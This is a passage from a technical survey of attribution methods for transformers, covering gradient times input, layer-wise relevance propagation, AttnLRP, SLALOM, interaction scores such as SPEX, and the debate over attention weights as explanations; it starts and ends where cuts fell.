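The first term is the effect of changing a value with the weights fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights.

| Part of gradient times input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the value | 0.731 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Through the weights | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Total | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 |

The total exceeds the output by 27%, although the gradient is correct. Raising $x_1$ by 1% raises the output by about 1% of 0.928. This 0.928 measures the output's sensitivity to $x_1$, which in attention, unlike in the bias-free MLP, is not the same as $x_1$'s share of the output.

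In this example the excess equals the variance of the tokens' values under the attention weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general version for an attention head. If the scores and values both average zero under the attention weights, the error is

$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the head's output for token $j$ and $q_{:j}$ lists the scores that this token gives to all the others. The covariance is large when the tokens with high scores also have high values. The factor 2 appears because a score depends on two tokens, the one that attends and the one that receives attention, whereas the small example has only one dependence. The error can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

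Holding the weights constant at 0.731 and 0.269 turns the layer into the linear function $0.731x_1+0.269x_2$. Gradient times input then gives scores of (0.731, 0), which sum to the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores here without holding the weights constant, although the two methods differ in general.

Treating the attention weights as constant leaves out the 0.197 in the table, which is the first token's influence on where attention goes. The second token scores zero in every version, yet deleting it would leave all the weight on the first token and raise the output from 0.731 to 1. In a full attention head with constant weights, the token that attends gets no credit for its effect on the attention weights, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word would get no credit from that head.

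### Normalisation removes almost all the credit

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input must then add up to zero, apart from a small constant $\epsilon$ that the layer includes to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues give the exact relation, where $\mathcal{R}$ is gradient times input before and after the layer:

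$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output in two trained models, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. In the digit model, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output, so higher outputs tended to come with lower sums.

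### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) imposes conservation at every layer. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. The method starts with the output, calls it relevance, and requires each layer to hand down all the relevance it receives:

$$\sum_i R_i^{\,l-1}=\sum_j R_j^{\,l}$$

For a linear layer with $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$, the usual rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its value:

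$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. In the small MLP, the first hidden unit has a relevance of 2. It passes 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, and the second unit passes 1 to $x_2$. The result is (3, 0), the same as gradient times input. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input can be written as an LRP rule, and on ReLU MLPs the two methods agree when $\epsilon$ is negligible. They differ at layers whose output doesn't scale with their input.

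With a bias of 1 in the first unit, LRP gives 3 to $x_1$, −1 to $x_2$ and 1 to the bias. Conservation then holds only if the bias counts as an extra input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the tokens' scores equal the output exactly only when every bias is zero, and suggest using this to test LRP software for errors.

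*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application of LRP to transformers, measured the relevance of attention heads but did not trace relevance back to the input words. The standard LRP rules do not cover softmax or the product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

### Constant weights and constant scale

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by making the difficult parts linear. For attention they hold the weights $p_{ij}$ constant and apply the usual linear rule:

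$$\mathcal{R}(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,\mathcal{R}(y_j)$$

The rule for LayerNorm treats the standard deviation as a constant, so the layer only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. A programmer can implement both rules with "detach", which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it calculates gradients. The network's output doesn't change, and ordinary gradient times input on the modified network gives the LRP scores.

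To test the rules, they replaced every word in a text with a placeholder, then restored the words from highest score to lowest and tracked the probability of the correct class. A good ordering raises this probability early, which gives a larger area under the probability curve. For the molecules (BACE) and the digits (MNIST), they restored graph nodes instead, using Graphormer, a graph transformer.

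| Method | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone made the ordering slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. It helped more in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring words first and measured the error in the output. In that test, adding it to the normalisation rule reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56.

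The results on the digits are a reason not to treat conservation as a measure of faithfulness. Gradient times input produced scores that were very far from adding up to the output, yet it ordered the inputs almost as well as both rules together. A method can also conserve the output perfectly without explaining anything, for example by giving every word an equal share.

### AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that treating the attention weights as constants assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. Their method also passes relevance through the weights. On the input (1, 0), it works as follows.

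1. The output is the sum $0.731\times1+0.269\times0$. The second product is zero, so the first one receives all 0.731 of the relevance.
2. The product rule gives each factor an equal share. The first token's value gets 0.366 and its attention weight gets 0.366.
3. The softmax rule passes the weights' relevance to the attention scores: $R_i^{\,l-1}=x_i\bigl(R_i^{\,l}-s_i\sum_jR_j^{\,l}\bigr)$, where $s_i$ is the softmax output. For the first token this is $1\times(0.366-0.731\times0.366)=0.098$. The second token gets 0.
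4. The first token's total is $0.366+0.098=0.464$.

The remaining 0.267, over a third of the output, goes to neither token. The softmax rule uses a linear approximation of the softmax at the current input, and the approximation's constant term absorbs this remainder. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros still returns weights of $1/N$, much as a layer with a bias returns a nonzero output when its input is zero. Earlier versions of LRP redistributed the constant term's relevance to the inputs. If an input is zero but still receives relevance, the next rule divides by almost zero. In a question about an Everest expedition, relevance then ranged from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, compared with −4 to 4 under AttnLRP or constant weights.

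The result of 0.464 is exactly half of the 0.928 that gradient times input gives. Arras and colleagues show why: AttnLRP's product rule is the same as gradient times input with the gradient halved at each product. Here every path from the input to the output passes through one product. In a real head, the attention scores are products of queries and keys, so relevance that travels through the weights is halved twice and relevance that travels through the values only once. Written for whole matrices, where $A$ holds the weights, $V$ the values and $O=AV$ the output, the first of these splits is

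$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\epsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

For normalisation, AttnLRP also treats the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

### How the rules performed

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from an input twice, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7b, gradient times input scored 0.18, barely above the −0.07 for random scores. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, constant weights 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93, with error margins of about 0.13. On film reviews with the same model, gradient times input scored 0.12, integrated gradients 1.23, constant weights 1.72 and AttnLRP 2.50.

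The choice of attention rule hardly mattered for ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Gradient times input scored 0.80 and the constant-weight method scored 2.53. The constant-weight method rose to 6.06 with a different rule for the linear layers, which gives extra weight to contributions that agree in sign with a unit's total. AttnLRP with the same change scored 6.19. Users must tune the extra weight for each model and dataset.

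Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, later ran a test in which AttnLRP did not always perform best. They collected 29,000 sentences and explained why a model preferred a singular or plural verb. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
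| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| LRP with constant weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 86.7% | 69.0% |

ALTI-Logit also holds attention weights constant, but does not trace credit back through the MLP blocks. It did best on GPT-2, where AttnLRP did worse than constant weights. AttnLRP and constant weights ranked in the same order on the larger version of each model. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between these models, which are all transformers with similar components. Gradient times input did poorly on BERT, but the size of the gradient alone did as well as AttnLRP, so gradients in general did not fail there. The test measures how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the model.

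### The order of multiplication

AttnLRP's product rule can assign different scores to the inputs of the same function depending on how the network groups its multiplications, which gradients do not do. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network first computes $x_1x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it starts with $x_2x_3$, they are (12, 6, 6). If it multiplied all three numbers in a single step, the general form of the rule would give (8, 8, 8).

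Standard attention has a softmax between its two matrix products, which fixes their order. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a programmer can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, which are equal, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and explained their predictions on small images of digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

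They also compared AttnLRP with constant weights on BERT, using leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is masked. The correlation with these scores was 0.52 for constant weights and 0.22 for AttnLRP on SST, the parent dataset of SST-2, and 0.26 and 0.25 on IMDB. Skipping the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. One likely reason is that the rule uses a linear approximation at the current input. When a token already has nearly all the attention, a small change to its score has almost no effect, but removing the token would have a large one.

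This is weaker evidence against AttnLRP than it seems. When You and colleagues removed words cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant words slightly better than constant weights on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). Leave-one-out scored 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. Masking one word at a time can miss words that duplicate each other, so a method may differ from leave-one-out and still be better at finding the words that matter together.

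### New rules for new kinds of attention

Software can calculate the gradient of any new layer from the derivatives of its basic operations. LRP also needs a rule for dividing relevance at each nonlinear step, and often more than one rule is reasonable. For example, Mixtral 8x7b uses a softmax to choose which of several MLPs will process each token. On a question-answering test, the top-scoring token fell inside the correct answer 50% of the time when LRP treated softmax weights as constants, and 96% of the time with AttnLRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which doesn't choose between MLPs this way, the figures were 91% and 94%.

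Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to only one of their seven image transformers and listed it as undefined on the other six, including one with linear attention. "Undefined" is too strong if it means that no rules could exist, because someone could write LRP rules for the operations in those networks. Attention rollout, by contrast, cannot work without attention matrices.

Existing LRP software attaches a rule to each type of layer and needs a modified copy of every supported model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to avoid this in *Always Keep Your Promises*. Their DynamicLRP attaches rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that the software already keeps for computing gradients. That record omits some numbers LRP needs. For instance, the gradient of $a+b$ does not depend on $a$ or $b$, so the software does not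 store them. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation at such points and reconstructs the missing values from operations closer to the input.

The rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, and the explanations scored about as well as those of specialised software on two image models. An operation counts as covered if it has a rule, even if that rule divides relevance poorly. For the sum $3+(-1)=2$, the usual LRP rule assigns the two terms relevances of 3 and −1, while the addition rule used here divides relevance by absolute size and assigns 1.5 and 0.5. Explanations from a method that works one operation at a time also depend on the order in which a programmer writes a product.

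Other successors keep AttnLRP's framework. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for token positions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that process images and text, but leaves out the relevance of biases because that relevance does not depend on the input. Its token scores therefore need not add up to the output, although the paper presents conservation as a property of the method.

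### Graph networks fall on both sides

The neighbour weights in a graph convolution do not depend on the nodes' features. If a node averages two neighbours with features 1 and 0, the output is ½ and gradient times input gives (½, 0). With ReLU activations and no biases or normalisation layers, the output of a stack of such layers scales with its input, and the scores sum to the output as they do in an MLP. A graph attention network computes its weights from the features, so its gradient has the same extra term as in the softmax example. Ali and colleagues' graph experiments used only Graphormer, so they do not show how much this difference matters between trained graph convolution and graph attention networks.

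The weights of a graph convolution are constant only while the graph stays the same. They depend on how many edges each node has, so deleting one edge also changes the weights of the remaining neighbours. Scores for node features can therefore add up exactly without showing how much each edge contributed.

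## Why transformers do not fit additive importance scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation can score the words in a text so that the scores add up to a transformer's output. But deleting a word with a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily lower the output by 0.8, although people often read the scores that way. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that no set of word scores can match the effects of deleting words in a transformer, because attention averages its inputs. The proof is correct for the simplified transformer the paper describes, but it does not cover BERT or the way SHAP software usually removes words.

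### Two meanings of "adding up"

LIME's linear model assumes that a word contributes the same amount whichever other words are present. SHAP makes the weaker guarantee that its scores add up to the output for the full text minus the output with every word masked, as *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) formulates it for text. This equation does not determine the output when only some words are masked.

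Leemann and colleagues point out that users still treat SHAP and LRP scores as an implicit linear model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) also places six attribution methods for language models in one additive framework. An additive model of a text with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ has the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i)$$

where $b$ is an offset and $w_i(t)$ is the score of token $t$ at position $i$.

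### The proof

The proof starts with a transformer that has one attention layer and accepts texts of any length up to some limit. It has no positional embeddings, the vectors that tell a real transformer where each token stands. The model classifies a text from the vector at one position $r$, so its output is

$$F=g\Bigl(h_r,\ \sum_j a_{rj}v_j\Bigr)$$

where $h_r$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{rj}$ are the attention weights, $v_j$ are the value vectors, and $g$ stands for everything after the attention step.

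Now suppose the text is the word "perfect" repeated $k$ times. All the tokens have the same vector and attention score, so the softmax gives each a weight of $1/k$. The average of $k$ copies of $v$ is $v$, and $h_r$ is also the same for every $k$, so the output doesn't depend on how many times the word appears. In an additive model, adding the $k$th copy changes the output by $w_k(\text{perfect})$, so this score must be zero for every $k > 1$. The same holds for every other word. The only additive functions left are constants and functions of the first token alone.

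Adding attention heads doesn't help, because each one returns its own unchanged average. Adding layers doesn't help either. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector, whatever the length of the text, so the same argument applies to the next layer. It also applies to models like GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because those weights still sum to one.

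An MLP that receives a fixed vector of word counts can represent a linear function exactly, for example with one ReLU unit per word. It can also approximate a sum of nonlinear functions by giving each feature its own hidden units. But training rarely produces such a network, and an MLP that computes $x_1x_2$ is no more additive than a transformer. The theorem is about what an architecture can represent, so it does not guarantee that additive scores are accurate for trained MLPs.

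### Averages lose the count

The argument depends on averaging, and the softmax matters only because its weights sum to one. A model that passes the mean of its word vectors to an MLP has the same limitation. If the model added the vectors instead, $k$ copies of $v$ would give $kv$, and a linear output layer could return a sum of word scores. Likewise, a graph network that averages its nodes gives the same output for a star-shaped graph as for two separate copies of it.

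Research on counting has reached the same conclusion. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that without positional encodings or a causal mask, attention preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so it cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". Adding positional encodings that repeat in a cycle may not restore the count. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows for an idealised one-layer model that a short string can stand in for a long one if it preserves the last token and the proportions of tokens at each point in the cycle.

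In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard transformer had to count the cells of each colour in a grid and reached 25% to 32% accuracy across eight test conditions. A variant without the softmax reached 100% in all eight. Its name, No-LayerNorm-Count, suggests that it also lacked layer normalisation, so removing the softmax may not explain the whole difference.

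### Positions and special tokens

Real transformers have positional embeddings, and *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) notes that even a simple one that marks the last position removes the limit on counting. Leemann and colleagues reply that the MLP after the attention layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than it can store answers for. This reply is weak because the MLP doesn't need a separate answer for each text. If attention is uniform, the MLP only needs to multiply the average by the length.

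BERT has another source of information about length, a special classification token at the start of every text. Suppose this token and the $n$ words after it get equal attention. One coordinate of the average can hold $\sum_i w(t_i)/(n+1)$. Another can hold $1/(n+1)$, if the special token has a 1 there and every word has a 0. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum of the word scores. For three copies of a word with a score of 1.5, the coordinates are 1.125 and 0.25, and their ratio is 4.5. A large enough MLP can approximate this division for all lengths up to a limit. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a softmax model that uses a beginning-of-sequence token in a similar way and counts with only two hidden units.

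Leemann and colleagues treat the classification token as an ordinary word, so their repeated texts contain only one kind of token. A text given to BERT always contains at least two kinds. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out additive functions for BERT, though training may not produce them.

### Trained transformers on an additive task

Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed scores, from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect". They summed each text's word scores to get the log odds of a positive label, then drew the label at random with those odds. They trained unmodified versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The correct log odds rise by 1.5 with every copy, but the transformers' outputs were almost constant, however many layers they had. The outputs of two-layer ReLU networks stayed close to the correct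 log odds.

A four-layer BERT gave these outputs:

| Text | BERT's output |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

With an offset of zero, "perfect" must score 2.5 in first position and 0 in second position to match the first two rows, and "worst" must score −2.6 in first position to match the third. An additive model must then give "worst perfect" a score of −2.6, but BERT gave it 0.0.

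SHAP scores for the repeated word were above the true value of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. But if a model gives the same output for any number of copies, dividing that output among the copies describes the model correctly. The transformers had not learned the rule behind the data, so no explanation method could have recovered it from them.

The test texts also differed greatly from the training texts, whose lengths followed a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and a maximum of 30. Under that distribution, fewer than two texts in 10,000 have five words or fewer. When most texts have about 15 words, a model can do well by averaging the scores and multiplying by 15. The experiment shows how these transformers extrapolate, but they might have learned to add if the training texts had varied more in length.

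### SLALOM

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement that gives each token two scores. In the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), the value $v(t)$ is the output for a text that contains only that token, and the importance $s(t)$ determines the token's weight when others are present:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}$$

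Suppose token A has value 2 and importance 0, and token B has value −1 and importance 1. Their weights are $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$ and $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$, so the output for both together is

$$0.27\times2+0.73\times(-1)\approx-0.19$$

The values of A and B add up to 1, but the output is −0.19. Deleting B raises the output to 2, a change of 2.19, although B's value is only −1. Adding a second A to the text with both A and B raises the output to 0.27, but repeating A in a text that contains only A has no effect.

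A transformer can represent any SLALOM, and the scores can be calculated from its outputs. The output for a single-token text is that token's value. In the example, A's weight is $(-0.19+1)/(2+1)\approx0.27$, the distance from B's output to the joint output divided by the distance from B's output to A's. The log odds of this weight, $\log(0.27/0.73)\approx-1$, equal A's importance minus B's. Adding the same number to every importance leaves the weights unchanged, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances by convention. For a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens, $2|\mathcal V|-1$ outputs are enough in theory. Since this calculation is numerically unstable, Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to many sampled texts instead.

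For comparison with other methods, the two scores are combined into one, $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$. This formula is derived from the effect of slightly reducing a word's presence, but the full derivative is $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i)-F)$, and the combined score leaves out $F$, the weighted average of the words' values. A mildly positive word in a very positive review lowers that average, so its derivative is negative, but its combined score is positive.

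### How well SLALOM predicts a transformer

On the ten-word texts, SLALOM predicted the transformers' outputs better than a linear model in all twelve combinations of architecture and depth. The mean squared error was 0.073 for SLALOM and 0.263 for the linear model on a one-layer BERT, and 0.169 and 0.203 on a one-layer GPT-2. The true log odds have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs varied on a similar scale, even the linear model's errors were small on typical texts. An additive model with a separate score for each word and position did worst. It includes every linear model as a special case, so its poor result probably reflects the penalty used to fit it.

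Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The most accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than AttnLRP, the next best method. They had fitted this version to texts with up to five tokens removed, which closely resemble the test texts. KernelSHAP gives most weight to texts with very few or nearly all words masked, so SLALOM's advantage over SHAP may partly come from the texts used for fitting.

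SLALOM did not consistently rank words better. The next table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 for tests that delete or insert the highest-scoring words first. Higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion.

| Method | IMDB deletion | Yelp deletion | IMDB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.032 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.094 |
| AttnLRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.041 |
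| SLALOM, fast version | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.049 |
| SLALOM, most accurate version | 0.866 | 0.687 | 0.032 |

SHAP matched or beat both versions of SLALOM in every column, so an additive score can put words in a useful order even when it poorly predicts the effect of removing them. SLALOM ranked words well for a fully connected network that received weighted word counts, scoring 0.960 on deletion against 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. A good SLALOM score on this kind of test is therefore not evidence that a model averages its inputs.

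Values correlated more strongly than importances with word scores from a simple count-based classifier, with average correlations of 0.64 and 0.34. The two scores predicted which words people had marked as relevant almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.716 and 0.724.

### Masking keeps the length fixed

The theorem compares texts of different lengths, but many explanation programs keep the length fixed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between deleting a word, which can turn "This movie is great" into "This movie great", and replacing it with a neutral token. SHAP for text usually replaces words with a mask token, and *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses a padding token. Padding keeps the length fixed only if the model attends to it as it would to a word.

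At a fixed length of $n$, an average is just a sum divided by $n$. Take a transformer that gives every token equal attention, with a value of 4.5 for "perfect" and 0 for the mask token:

| Copies of "perfect" left out of three | Output if the rest are deleted | Output if the rest are masked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With masking, this transformer is exactly additive, and each copy has a score of 1.5. It is also a SLALOM with equal importances, so a transformer can represent it using Leemann and colleagues' construction.

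Unequal importances also make masking non-additive. If the mask token has value 0 and importance 0, then masking B in the earlier example gives an output of 1, masking A gives −0.73, and masking both gives 0. Additive scores would give 0.27 with neither masked, but the actual output is −0.19.

The removal rule may matter less when the goal is to rank explanation methods. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared setting the attention to unimportant words to zero with replacing those words with random ones. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B, and random words made the explanations slightly less faithful for GPT-2, but the methods kept the same relative order under both rules.

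A Shapley value can also be a valid summary of a function that isn't additive. If an empty text has an output of 0, deletion gives Shapley values of 1.40 for A and −1.60 for B. They add up to −0.19 before rounding, and each is the token's average effect over the two possible orders of adding the tokens. The theorem is a reason to reject these values only as predictions of what deleting a token does, since deleting B raises the output by 2.19, not 1.60.

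### Scores for groups of words

Interactions between words are also an obstacle to additive scores. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" makes the predicted sentiment negative. SHAP-type methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, which don't show that the words form a double negative. SLALOM has a similar difficulty because it uses a weighted average of word values. Removing a word lowers that average only if the word's value was above it, so SLALOM would have to give "never" a strongly positive value.

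SPEX scores groups of words. It represents the output under every masking pattern as a sum of terms, each depending on a group of inputs, and searches for the few large terms without listing every group. Kang and colleagues replaced words or sentences with an unknown-word token, which keeps the text length fixed, and tested how well each explanation predicted the outputs for 10,000 random masks. On film reviews with DistilBERT and two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score inputs individually. Additive scores can therefore be less faithful even where the theorem does not apply. But random masks hide about half the text, so this test is harder than removing a few words.

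Sampling more masks may not close the gap between a linear model and one that includes interactions. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX that needs less compute, the linear model stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while the model with interactions kept improving.

In one case, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

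*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) takes a simpler approach for models that control robots. It keeps Shapley values as averages and adds a separate score for pairs of inputs:

$$I_{ij}=\mathbb E_S\bigl[V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S\cup\{j\})+V(S)\bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the outcome when only the listed inputs are present, and $S$ is a random set of other inputs. For A and B with masking, the score is $-0.19-1+0.73+0=-0.46$, which is the amount by which the additive prediction was wrong.

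Such scores are harder to compute and to read. At its standard setting, SPEX needs about 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per text, depending on length, and it can fail if the output depends on many interactions at once. Kang and colleagues tested it on transformers, so their results do not show whether an MLP trained on the same task would need fewer interaction terms.

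## Attention weights as explanations in one layer and in many

Attention weights are easy to read as an explanation because the model computes them for every prediction and they sum to one. They match other measures of importance best in a model that encodes each word separately and then averages the results once. Recurrent encoders and stacked attention layers mix the words before the final average, so a large weight on a position no longer means that the word there matters.

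### What a weight leaves out

Take an attention-pooling model that encodes each token separately and has a linear output layer. As in SLALOM, each token then has a number, here called its vote, and the output is the weighted average of the votes. For a text of three tokens with an output of 2, the numbers might be:

| Token | Weight | Vote | Weight times vote | Fall in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
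| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.75 |

Deleting A, the token with the largest weight, raises the weights of B and C to 0.6 and 0.4 but leaves the output at 2, because A's vote equals the weighted average. The model would also output 2 for the full text if it gave A, B and C weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Very different weights can therefore produce the same prediction even in the simplest attention model.

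### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as an explanation. The weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their models had a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. For comparison, they also trained models that encode each word separately with a linear layer and a ReLU. The two encoders performed similarly on text classification, but the simpler one was much worse at answering questions.

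They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM and from 0.65 to 0.81 with the separate encoder.

Part of that gap comes from how Jain and Wallace calculated the gradient. They held the attention weights constant, so with the separate encoder the gradient for a word contains that word's weight as a factor, which guarantees some correlation. In a BiLSTM, changing one word changes the vectors at many positions, so the word's gradient combines the weights of all those positions. Jain and Wallace also removed one word at a time and let the model recompute its weights, which avoids this problem. The correlation between weights and the effects of removal was still about 0.375 higher with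 the separate encoder. This is the best evidence that attention weights are most informative about the input when the encoder has not already mixed the words. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found the same pattern in medical records, also using gradients.

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM model gave a high weight to "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 either way. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

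### How the encoder separates weights from words

Suppose a two-word text has attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If each position's vector contains only its own word, the second word supplies 90% of the weighted average. But if the encoder mixes the words so that the second position's vector is 70% the first word and 30% the second, the first word supplies $0.1+0.9\times0.7=0.73$ of the average, even though its position has the smaller weight. A real BiLSTM mixes words nonlinearly, so no exact percentages exist.

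Mixing also explains why shuffling the weights can have so little effect. If every position's vector contains similar information, almost any set of weights gives nearly the same average. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Mohankumar and colleagues that traced the weakness of attention explanations in LSTM models to this similarity.

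Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed tokens by setting their attention weights to zero. According to Liu and colleagues, Serrano and Smith concluded that a large weight does not necessarily mean that an input is important to the prediction. An unimportant input can get a large weight even without mixing, as token A does, so a failed removal test alone does not show that the encoder is the cause.

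### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. For a film review of average length in their data, they could adjust 179 weights, one per token, to reproduce a single output number. Finding weights this way does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction even if others are possible.

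They therefore trained a rival model, with a single set of parameters for all texts, to make the same predictions as the original using different attention weights. This produced different weights for the binary classification tasks, but they were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get different weights with this method for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternatives may be harder to find when the model chooses among more than two answers, although the failure could also be due to a problem with the training.

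In another check, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with equal attention weights for all positions. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a model that does not need it. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. The attention weights were quite stable on the film review sentences in SST, but varied widely for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records. Since ordinary retraining produces very different weights for those patients, it is less surprising that a special search can find them too.

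Their final test used the weights to guide an MLP that processes each word separately. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
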